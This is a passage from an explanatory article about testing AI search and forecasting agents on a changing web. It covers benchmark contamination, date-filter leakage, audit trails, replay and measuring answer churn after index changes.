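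LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated as developers train models on text from 2026. Writing new questions takes a lot of expert labour, and scores on the new set aren't directly comparable with other models' scores on the old one. The team keeps archived snapshots of the benchmark so others can reproduce results, but this brings back some of the freezing that the live test was meant to avoid.

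### Maintaining tasks on a changing web

A tester who uses live pages can't rely on an answer key, because the right answer may change before the next test. *Mind2Web 2* instead uses a marking scheme for each task that states what any correct answer must satisfy. A program built on a language model breaks the answer into parts and checks each requirement, including whether the cited pages support the answer's statements.

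The scheme is a tree of yes-or-no checks. One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece earns credit only if it passes all its checks, and the score is the average of those credits. The budget is a critical check, so failing it reduces the whole score to zero. A list with four acceptable pieces scores 0.8 if it is within the budget and 0 if it isn't. The average task has 50 nodes in its tree, and the largest has 603.

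An evaluator repeated 720 of the program's checks by hand and disagreed with 35. On review, the evaluator was wrong in 27 of these cases and the program was wrong in seven, so the program was right about 99% of the time. The team also saves the text and a screenshot of each cited page before marking, which preserves the evidence for an answer even if a shop changes its prices the next day.

Several design choices help the tasks survive changes to the web. Most tasks don't require a particular website, so an agent can use another source if one closes. The team excluded answers that change almost continuously, such as exchange rates. They also promised to review the tasks periodically and to repair or replace any that website changes have made much easier or harder. According to the changelog on the *Mind2Web 2* dataset page, in October 2025 they replaced fixed dates in several tasks with relative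 periods, such as "the past three months", which can keep a task usable for years.

Such repairs keep the test relevant but make scores from different years harder to compare. A task with a relative date has new correct answers each season, which may be easier to find in one season than in another. The team plans to put dates on leaderboard results, which will alert readers to this problem but can't correct for it.

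An agent tested on the live web can also act on real systems, for example by submitting a form. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

### When a search finds the answer key

The main objection to live testing is the risk of search-time contamination, which occurs when a search agent finds a benchmark's questions or answers online during a test. Developers usually publish benchmarks so that others can use them, and people then copy the questions to forums, revision sites and code repositories. An agent may find the answer key without looking for it, for example by searching for the symptoms in a medical exam question.

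The first researchers to discuss the problem formally, in 2025, looked for visits to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored. That method misses copies on other sites and counts pages that contain no answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes three types of contamination and gives a different detection method for each.

- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include an address that suggests benchmark material, whether or not the agent opens it. The team's software compares each address with a list of patterns, such as the names of benchmarks, Hugging Face, GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet.
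- **Question-context leakage.** The agent retrieves a page that contains the question's wording or its specific source, but not the answer. The software finds the longest run of characters that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question. A shared run of 150 characters in a question of 200 gives 0.75.
- **Explicit answer leakage.** The agent retrieves a page that has both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and reports a leak only if it finds long word-for-word stretches of the question with the right answer attached. A similar question about a patient of another age doesn't count.

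The third detector is the most dependable. When people checked the leaks it had reported, about 95% were real on one benchmark and all were real on another. On the second benchmark, they also looked for leaks it had missed and found that it had caught 83% of the total. The first detector uses much broader patterns. They include the bare words "test" and "question", so it may flag an ordinary page about blood tests.

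The team ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. In the table, a question is "flagged" if at least one search returned a suspicious address.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Correct, all questions | Correct, not flagged | Correct, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 87.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
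| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 76.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 24.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and its questions appear on many revision sites. The agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of them. On the other five benchmarks it found answers to less than 8% of the questions.

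The agent usually adopted an answer once it had found one. On MedMCQA, its current answer was correct 19% of the time at the step where a leak occurred and 79% of the time at the next step. These figures overstate the change somewhat, because the team counted a step with no answer as wrong, and an agent often hasn't answered yet in the middle of a search. Some websites listed the options in a different order from the test, which misled the agent at first, but it often corrected itself a step or two later.

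### Why leaked answers are not the same as inflated scores

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions. This matches the difference between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the unflagged questions (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong.

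The rest of the difference may have nothing to do with contamination. The comparison depends on flagged and unflagged questions being equally hard, which the team states as an assumption but does not test. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scores lower on the flagged questions, but finding benchmark material is unlikely to have made it worse. More plausibly, the agent searches longer when a question is hard and so has more chances to come across a suspicious address. The bias can also go the other way if easy questions from well-known exams are copied to more websites.

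The size of the effect on MedMCQA depends on the same assumption. The agent answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers correctly, and about 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks raised the total score by about 2.5 points. The agent scored 72.5% on the whole benchmark with web search turned off. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added more than 5 points.

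Frequent exposure to leaked answers can inflate an agent's score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so search, including the leaks, can have added only about 2 points. To measure inflation properly, a tester would run the same questions twice with live search, once with the leaking pages blocked and once with them available.

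Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Valyu, a commercial agent that searches curated collections, found no leaked answers to the same 100 MedQA questions. But it found leaked answers to most of the 100 questions tested from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from medical abstracts that Valyu can search. A frozen corpus can leak answers in the same way if it contains the documents used to make the test.

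Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, controlled access to benchmarks, and publication of everything an agent searched for and read. Supporters of live tests can adopt the last two. New questions also help, because nobody has had time to copy them, but this protection ends soon after publication. LiveBrowseComp is on Hugging Face, so testers who use it now should block its pages or check whether their agents visited them. The marking programs for 120 of the *Mind2Web 2* tasks were at first private, but the October 2025 update released them to anyone who agrees to share contact details.

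### Simulating past forecasts

Live sources cause a different problem when the test is about the past. A developer can test how well an agent predicts events by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The answers can't leak, but the developer may have to wait months for a score. It is quicker to ask about an event whose outcome is known and let the agent read only what was available before some earlier date. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after that date reaches the agent.

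Forecasters usually state a probability, and testers often mark them with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Finland joined NATO in 2023, so someone who gave an 80% chance in 2021 that a new state would join before 2024 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question. Someone who gave 30% scores 0.49. Answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25.

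Many developers have relied on search engines' date filters to keep out later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether these filters work. For each of 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to pages from before the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. The language model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

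| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a major leak (at least one page scoring 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer revealed (at least one page scoring 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rates for questions are high partly because each question had many pages, and a single bad page was enough to count the question. That is still the right measure for an agent that may read any of them. The scoring model's scores matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the filters clearly let through a lot of later information.

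Later information got past the filters in four ways. The simplest is an update to an old page. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. New material can also appear around an old article. For the same question, a 2016 article included a link to a related story that reported a launch in December 2023.

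Dates on web pages can be wrong as well. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a tester who relied on that date would have accepted the page. The fourth mechanism is the absence of an expected event. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline included no war in the relevant period, so a model could infer the answer.

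Older cutoff dates leak more, probably because people have had longer to edit the pages. On Google, about 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They selected 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer, and gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages. With only pages that had major leaks, it fell to 0.108 (0.10 in the paper's abstract). A developer who relied on the date filter might have credited the agent with forecasting skill it didn't have, since the clean pages barely improved its score.

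The fall would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks and separated the few leaking pages from the dozens of clean ones an agent would also have found. They recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web instead.

### A dated archive with screened live pages

A snapshot can prevent these leaks, but it limits the agent to what somebody collected. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a snapshot with live search. Its benchmark, FABench, asks 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects such as company earnings, drug approvals and elections. The snapshot contains about 20 million English news pages that a web archive captured before that date, and the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles from before then.

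When an agent asks for ten search results, the archive supplies five and a live search engine supplies up to five more. Before the agent sees the live results, the software filters them by date, but only to narrow the candidates. It then downloads the current version of each page, removes menus and advertisements, and rejects known prediction-market sites. It replaces any Wikipedia article with the last version from before 1 July. The agent never sees the search engine's titles and summaries, because they might reflect later events.

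A language model then removes any remaining lists of related stories and judges whether the rest of the text was public before the cutoff. It withholds the whole page if it finds later information or can't determine the timing. The model isn't given the question or its outcome. The filter in an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, was given the outcome, and it removed a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction had come true. Removing correct predictions would make the evidence misleading.

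In the runs that used only live search, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When the team repeated the review of 3,087 pages with a more thorough setting, the decisions matched for 95.7% of them. Fourteen pages admitted in the first review were judged in the second to contain later information.

The team tested eight models without search, with each source alone, and with both. They converted Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50.

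| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Everything in the archive predates the cutoff, so it provides a check on the live pages. All eight models scored higher with the screened web than with the archive, by an average of 0.9 points on the questions that every model answered. Some of this lead may come from leaks that the reviewer missed, and some from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. In the date-filter experiment, leaking pages raised the score on the same index from about 51 to 67. That experiment used different questions and models, but a lead of less than one point suggests that the screening removed most of the leakage.

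Live web search helped most on technology, health and culture, where the best information often comes from companies and regulators rather than the news. It could also mislead. Models were asked whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September, which it did not. With the archive alone, no model put the chance above 40%, but with live search, four put it between 50% and 75%. Two of these gave more weight to a launch window they had found through social media than to a newer official statement that pointed to the end of the year or later.

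Even when individual pages are screened, search rankings can still leak later information. A live search engine ranks pages by their importance today, so a page may appear near the top because later events made it prominent, even if every word in it was written before the cutoff. Wang, Wang and Deng raise this objection to another benchmark. They avoid the problem in their archive by ranking documents with statistics from before the cutoff, but the live half of their search still depends on today's ranking.

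A later tester can repeat the archive searches exactly, but not the live ones. For live searches, the software logs every page and the reviewer's decision on it, so others can still check the screening.

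## The case for recording what the system read

FABench logs the live pages its agents read. The third view of unpinned sources applies the same idea to systems in everyday use. On this view, sources may change freely as long as every run leaves an audit trail, a record that lets a third party establish what the system read and did. Users get current information, and the operator can still explain an old answer.

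### What the record has to contain

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record of each answer must include the prompt, the retrieved text, the template that combined them and the model's configuration. For the retrieval step, it should list the chunks, the documents they came from, their relevance scores and the access filter, which determines what a user may see. An agent needs a longer record because it may search several times and use other tools.

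| Field | What an auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|
| User's question, full prompt and settings | What the user asked and what instructions the model had |
| Each search query, with its time and provider | Whether the system looked for the right thing, and where and when |
| Ranked results, with scores and access filter | Whether the right page came up, or a permission rule hid it |
| Text given to the model | Whether the answer follows from what the model read |
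| Tool definitions and responses | Whether the model misused a tool or the tool returned a wrong value |
| Versions of the model, encoder and index | Which components have changed since |
| Hashes of the saved items | Whether the items are still the same |

The citations in an answer can't replace the saved text. As *ProvenAI* (2026) points out, a model that receives ten passages and cites two may still have used the other eight. *ProvenAI* estimates each document's influence by removing it and running the system again. An auditor can do the same for an old answer only if the operator saved all ten passages and the model is still available.

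*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that leaves out this text. Agents must search many times to answer the benchmark's questions about photographs. They search Google through a service that gives no version number for its ranking, so the team records the provider, the query, the time, and each result's rank, address, title and snippet. An auditor can use these fields to check, for example, that an agent searched for the right shipping company, and to see which pages ranked first.

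However, the agent works from summaries of those pages. The software fetches the top three, cuts each to 30,000 characters, and has another model, Qwen3-32B, summarise it in at most five sentences. The team's list of recorded fields includes neither the page text nor the summary. If an agent gives the wrong founding year for a city, an auditor can't tell from those fields whether the page was wrong, Qwen3-32B introduced the error, or the agent misread a correct summary. He and colleagues put a date in any question whose answer might change, which keeps the answer key from going out of date but doesn't help explain a wrong answer.

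### A complaint after three months

On Saturday 5 September, a resident asks the town council's assistant when the library closes, and it answers 4 pm. The resident arrives at 3 pm and finds the doors shut, because the library has closed at 1 pm on Saturdays since the start of the month. An auditor takes up the complaint in December.

Suppose the council saved the text. The auditor can see that the retriever ranked the opening hours page first and that the model received "Saturday: 10 am to 4 pm". The model repeated its source correctly. The auditor then learns from the web team that they didn't correct the page until 8 September. The council needs to update its pages before new hours take effect, and a better model would have made no difference.

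Different saved text would have led to different conclusions. If the text had given 4 pm for the main library and 1 pm for this branch, the model would have chosen the wrong line. If the results had not included the opening hours page, the retriever would have been at fault.

Now suppose the council saved only the link. In December the auditor opens it and reads "Saturday: 10 am to 1 pm", so the model appears to have misread a correct page. The council might replace a model that was working properly and leave the real cause unfixed.

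A link with a hash of the page's text would prevent this mistake. The December text would give a different hash, so the auditor would know that the page had changed. If the web team had kept backups, the auditor could hash each one until one matched. The operator should hash the extracted text and not the whole page, because a new advertisement would change the page's hash.

The resident may not trust a record that the council wrote itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Take the simplified four-digit hash from the earlier example, and suppose that the contents of three entries have the hashes 6423, 7290 and 8749. The chain starts at 6423 and continues:

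6423 × 37 + 7290 = 244941, which shortens to 4941

4941 × 37 + 8749 = 191566, which shortens to 1566

If someone edits the first entry so that its hash becomes 2316, the last value becomes 9083. An auditor who recalculates the chain can find the first mismatch.

Because the council controls the whole log, it could still edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent entries. Sending the latest hash to an outside body every day would make both kinds of tampering detectable for entries logged before the latest submission. Commercial retrieval services don't yet offer this protection as standard. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including AWS and Google, and found that all offered retrieval logging but none offered cryptographic proof of what their retrieval corpora contained.

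The record may also need to start before retrieval. An AI system's explanation often depends on totals that other software calculated earlier, so *AuditWeave* (2026) covers data processing and retrieval in a single record.

### Finding out what a page used to say

An operator who saves only links depends on pages staying the same, or on someone else having a copy. Many pages change, as El Lahib and colleagues found when they tested date filters. Some of the later information they found, though, was in links and sidebars rather than the main text.

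Other pages become unavailable. Chen and colleagues lost some BrowseComp questions because their software couldn't fetch the supporting pages, although some of those pages may have been online but closed to automated visitors. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, replays its recorded tasks before each round of testing to catch such changes. If a replay fails, a language model looks for another way to complete the task, and the software drops the task if there isn't one. This avoids penalising agents for broken websites, but scores from different rounds may cover different tasks.

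A site may also block an auditor's software from a page that any person can open. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots that are not on an approved list. *Mind2Web 2* includes a tool that lets a person open a blocked page and save it by hand, which is practical for a small number of pages.

The usual fallback is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of web pages. Publishers have been restricting it since 2025. The New York Times began what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block" late that year, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a count by Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, of 241 news sites that disallowed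 at least one of the archive's crawlers, 87% of them owned by USA Today Co.

*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, May 2026) reported further restrictions by large American newspaper chains, including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing. The two counts cover different groups of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast the practice is spreading. The Guardian allows the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

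Publishers worry that AI companies could take their articles from the archive without permission. The New York Times gave this reason in a statement reported in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive replies that it limits the rate of access and watches for scraping, and Techdirt objects that publishers are acting on a harm they fear but haven't proven.

Blocks on web archive crawlers will leave auditors with fewer independent copies of news stories, which publishers sometimes revise after publication. A block prevents new copies, so it mainly affects investigations of answers given after it began. Filtering can also hide older copies. An operator whose system reads the news therefore can't rely on a web archive and has to save the text when the system reads it.

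### Replay and its limits

With saved text, developers can also replay a run by giving the system the recorded outputs of its earlier searches and tool calls. They can test a new prompt on the same text that led to a bad answer. If the answer varies between replays with the same model and prompt, the cause is randomness in generation, since the sources are identical.

But a record covers only the calls that the system made. Suppose the council's old model searched for "library Saturday closing time" and a new model searches for "branch library hours September". The record has no results for the second query, so the replay can't continue. The new query may well be better, but nobody can tell from the record what it would have returned in September.

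Small differences between requests cause the same problem. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, stores the results of many tool calls in advance. Agents still make calls that don't match the stored ones, for example because they write a city's name differently or give map coordinates to a different number of decimal places. *Weblica* (2026) describes a system that records web traffic to train agents. The requests contain timestamps and session codes that change at every visit, so the software removes these before it compares requests. This helps when a new request means the same as a recorded one, but not when the agent asks for something new.

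A tester can handle a missing call in three ways. One is to use only the stored results, called a cache, and return an error for any other call. Every result then comes from the original period, but a new model can score badly just because it searches differently from the old one.

Another option is to simulate the response. When a call doesn't match a stored one, *GroupTravelBench* gives the eight most similar stored calls to a language model, which writes a plausible result. StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use, also simulates missing responses. This may be good enough for testing whether an agent can plan a trip within a budget, even if the train fare is invented. It would be useless in the library investigation, because the auditor needs to know what was on the page.

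The last option is to make a live call. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes this arrangement for training search agents. If an agent repeats a stored request exactly, it gets the stored result. Otherwise, the software searches the live web. The live result is real but comes from the day of the replay, so a single run may combine a page from September with one from December. The developers also refresh the stored results periodically, so their cache can't serve as an archive unless they keep the earlier versions.

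An investigation of an old answer should use only recorded results. For comparing models, a large cache with live calls to fill the gaps is more practical, as long as the software marks each result as recorded, simulated or live and the tester reports the number of each. *GroupTravelBench* also logs every call missing from the cache, so researchers can later replace the simulated results with real ones.

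Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this with failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Two ways of reconstructing the runs gave very different success rates when the printed output had to match exactly. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers instead compared the final database state and the task checker's result. Exact text matching can therefore reject a replay that reached the right end state, while a looser test can accept one that differs in a way that matters to a later step. In the library case, a replay that ends in "4 pm" may have taken that answer from a different page than the original run did.

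### Privacy, copyright and storage

A record with full text can contain sensitive material. Residents may mention an illness or a benefits claim in their questions, and a retrieved document may contain personal details about someone else. Data protection law can limit how long an operator keeps such material and for what purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites India's data protection act, which restricts the use of retrieved personal data to the purpose the person agreed to. Permission to use someone's data in an answer may therefore not cover keeping it in a log for years. Laws that require logs can conflict with these limits. A court may also order the operator to hand the logs over.

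Partly for these reasons, the main open standard for tracing AI systems leaves the text out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the search query and the list of retrieved documents optional. If an operator turns on the list, each document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. An auditor who finds "doc_123, 0.95" has the same difficulty as one who has only a link.

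To capture the retrieved text, the operator has to turn on recording of tool results or of the model's complete input. For systems in public use where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. It has not yet defined a common format for these references. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions for AI systems were still in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

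Operators can remove some personal details and still have a useful record. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) tests how agents update what they have stored about patients when the source documents change. The researchers archived the prompts, responses and documents with pseudonyms for the patients. They then used these records to recalculate main results and re-mark the models' answers. But pseudonyms don't always prevent identification, because the remaining details may describe only one person.

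Publishing hashes instead of text gives stronger protection. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes this for anonymous peer review, where a reviewer can confirm that a document matches the log without the log revealing the document's contents. Hashes alone protect short texts poorly, because anyone could hash every possible closing time until one matched. The operator should therefore add a secret random value to each text before hashing it.

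Copyright mainly restricts what an operator can share. *VistaHop* calls for any release to contain only the web address and descriptive data for images without clear permission to redistribute. It also promises to remove images after justified complaints and to withdraw or replace the tasks that used them. For images without clear permission, outside testers then have only links, which may stop working. For text, an operator who may lawfully keep a private copy could let an auditor read it on the operator's own systems without publishing it.

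Storage is cheap for a small service. If the council's assistant reads five chunks of 2,000 characters for each answer and handles 1,000 questions a day, the text takes up about 10 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. If a research agent reads 24 pages of 30,000 characters for each question and handles a million questions a day, the text takes up about 260 terabytes a year before compression. The operator can reduce this by storing each version of a page once and logging only its hash each time the system reads it.

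Deleting the text after a fixed period reduces the storage cost and the privacy risk. The period has to be long enough for complaints to arrive. With a 30-day limit, the library's auditor would have had only a link.

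## The case for testing every source change as a new release

Companies usually test a new model before putting it behind an assistant, but they may check a rebuilt index less thoroughly, or not at all, because the model's version number hasn't changed. Ning and Li argue that a rebuild can change a system's behaviour just as a new model can, so operators should treat it as a release and compare the old and new snapshots question by question. A release test may catch a wrong answer before anyone receives it, whereas a log of what the assistant read helps explain the answer after someone complains.

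### Usefulness and compatibility

Ning and Li distinguish between utility and compatibility. A new snapshot has more utility if its answers are better on average, and it is compatible if it preserves the answers that people and software already rely on.

Suppose the council's assistant answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly before a rebuild and 82 after it. The rebuild may have corrected two answers and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected twelve and made ten correct ones wrong. The score is 82 either way, but in the second case residents get wrong answers to ten questions the assistant used to answer correctly.

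When an updated model gets something wrong that the old model got right, developers call the change a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that such flips can disrupt software that processes the model's output, even when the new model is better on average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the Qwen model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 2.8 points higher overall, but although it reliably improved on 306 questions, it reliably declined on 254.

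Replacing a retriever has a similar effect. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, the word-matching method, with each of three neural retrievers. They counted a question as supported if at least one relevant passage was among the top results. With ten results per question, the neural retriever E5 raised the number of supported questions in a set of 3,452 from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 and losing 63. On a set of 648 financial questions, another, BGE, gained 184 and lost 28, which was 9% of those that BM25 had supported. In all 45 combinations of retriever, question set and number of results that they tried, the new retriever supported more questions overall but lost some that BM25 had supported.

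However, counting lost passages is a poor way to find answers that have become wrong. Irankhah and Arif gave a small language model the passages from both the old and new retrievers, using questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Of the questions for which the new retriever lost support, only 15% to 21% went from a right answer to a wrong one, mainly because the model had usually been wrong already.

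Some answers also got worse on questions that both retrievers supported. For BGE, this happened on 9 of 143 questions sampled from a total of 6,341. If the sample is representative, about 400 right answers became wrong even though a relevant passage still reached the model, compared with 24 among the questions that lost support. HotpotQA questions need more than one passage, which may explain some of these failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that an operator should compare the answers as well as the retrieved documents.

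### Subtracting the noise floor

Comparing one old answer with one new answer overstates the effect of a source change, because some of the difference is noise. Ning and Li therefore collect two answers to each question from each snapshot. Let *k* be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For each question, *w* is the average agreement within the snapshots and *c* is the average agreement across them:

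*w* = ½ [*k*(old₁, old₂) + *k*(new₁, new₂)]

*c* = ¼ [*k*(old₁, new₁) + *k*(old₁, new₂) + *k*(old₂, new₁) + *k*(old₂, new₂)]

Excess answer churn is the average of *w* − *c* over all questions. In the table, A and B stand for two different answers.

| Question | Old answers | New answers | *w* | *c* | *w* − *c* | Raw disagreement (1 − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
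| 2 | A, A | B, B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A, A | A, B | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **Mean** | | | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

On the third question, the new snapshot gave two different answers, so its disagreement with the old one may be due to chance. The noise floor, 1 − *w*, averages one sixth. Subtracting it from the raw disagreement of one half leaves excess churn of one third.

Two answers give only a rough picture of any single question. Suppose the old snapshot always produces A and the new one produces A or B with equal probability. Two new answers will be AA a quarter of the time, one of each half the time, and BB a quarter of the time. Only the last case scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average over many such questions is 0.25. When the tester counts only identical answers as agreeing, the average for any question tends towards

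½ Σ (*p*_old(*y*) − *p*_new(*y*))²

where the sum covers every possible answer *y*. Because the formula squares the differences, large shifts count for much more than small ones. If an answer falls from nine times in ten to twice in ten, and a single alternative replaces it, the result is 0.49. A fall from nine times in ten to eight gives only 0.01.

A question can also score below zero. If each snapshot gives one A and one B, *w* is 0 and *c* is ½, so the question scores −½. Ning and Li keep these negative scores, which offset the positive scores that other questions get by chance.

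The tester has to measure the noise floor because it can be large. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one hosted model gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical requests. An operator who runs the model in-house may be able to remove most of the noise. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical outputs after switching to software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size.

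Cacioli measured the effect of asking each question only once, using two versions of the Llama model. Comparing one answer from each version missed 179 of the 425 questions whose results had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the models always got many of the questions right or always got them wrong, which raises the estimated reliability, so questions with less consistent results may need more repeats.

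### Growing an index sevenfold

Ning and Li tried their method on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The search service they used divides its FineWeb index into seven parts (shards). Their old snapshot contained one shard and their new one all seven. For each question, the system retrieved eight documents and gave the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, up to 1,200 characters of each. The model could also use its own knowledge or answer "unknown". Both answers from a snapshot used the same saved text, so the noise floor reflects only variation in the model.

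The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. Ning and Li chose the questions without regard to topic or difficulty, and fixed their analysis and success criteria in advance. A language model judged which answers meant the same thing, without being shown the reference answers or which snapshot each answer came from.

Answers from the same snapshot agreed in meaning 89.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% for answers from different snapshots. This difference, the excess answer churn, was 10.25 points before rounding. Exact match, the share of answers that match a reference answer ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, fell by only 1.5 points.

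Subtracting the disagreement between answers from the same snapshot made a bigger difference when Ning and Li compared wording instead of meaning. Answers from different snapshots disagreed 81.2% of the time and answers from the same snapshot 74.8%, which left excess churn of 6.4 points. A tester who had compared the wording of single answers would have blamed the new index for differences that were mostly ordinary variation.

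They repeated the experiment with 200 quiz questions from TriviaQA, and then with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 of the original questions.

| Test | Excess churn in meaning, points (95% interval) | Stable flips | Change in exact match, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4-Flash | 10.25 (7.2 to 13.4) | 40 of 400 | −1.5 |
| TriviaQA, V4-Flash | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.5) | 5 of 200 | +1.25 |
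| Natural Questions, V4-Pro | 8.75 (4.0 to 14.25) | 6 of 100 | +3.0 |

A question counts as a stable flip if the two old answers agree with each other, the two new answers agree, and neither old answer agrees with either new one. Each stable flip scores 1, so the 40 in the main test account for 10 of the 10.25 points (40/400). Most of the other answers kept their meaning, although on average the two snapshots shared only 1.2 of the eight documents retrieved for a question.

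Two matching answers are weak evidence that an answer is stable. If A and B are equally likely in both snapshots, one question in eight will still appear to flip, producing AA then BB, or BB then AA. The average score allows for this because other questions score negative, but a list of flips does not. A tester who wants to know whether a particular answer has changed should ask that question several more times.

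### Gains and losses that cancel

To see how so many answers could change while exact match barely moved, Ning and Li paired each question's first old answer with its first new answer, and its second old answer with its second new one. This gave 800 pairs for Natural Questions and 400 for TriviaQA.

| Change between snapshots | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference, then did not | 46 | 30 |
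| Did not match, then did | 34 | 35 |
| Net change | −12 of 800 (−1.5 points) | +5 of 400 (+1.25 points) |
| Two different answers, neither matching | 155 | 12 |

On Natural Questions, 46 pairs lost agreement with the reference and 34 gained it, so the score showed a net loss of only 12. Another 155 pairs did not affect the score because neither answer matched the reference. In 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched.

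Some of these non-matching answers were acceptable. A full sentence that contains the reference answer fails the exact-match test, and some questions have several reasonable answers. When asked for the top three in the Grand National, a British horse race, without a year, the system gave the 2013 result with one shard and the 2019 result with seven. A user who wanted the latest result would notice the difference even though exact match stayed the same.

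Each pair compares one answer with one other, so the pairs also include chance variation. They show how an average can hide changes, but excess churn gives a better estimate of how much change the new index caused.

### Limits of the experiment

The index always grew by adding the same shards in the same order, so Ning and Li can't separate the effect of a larger index from the effect of the particular pages added. Both models belong to the DeepSeek family, and neither searched repeatedly as an agent would.

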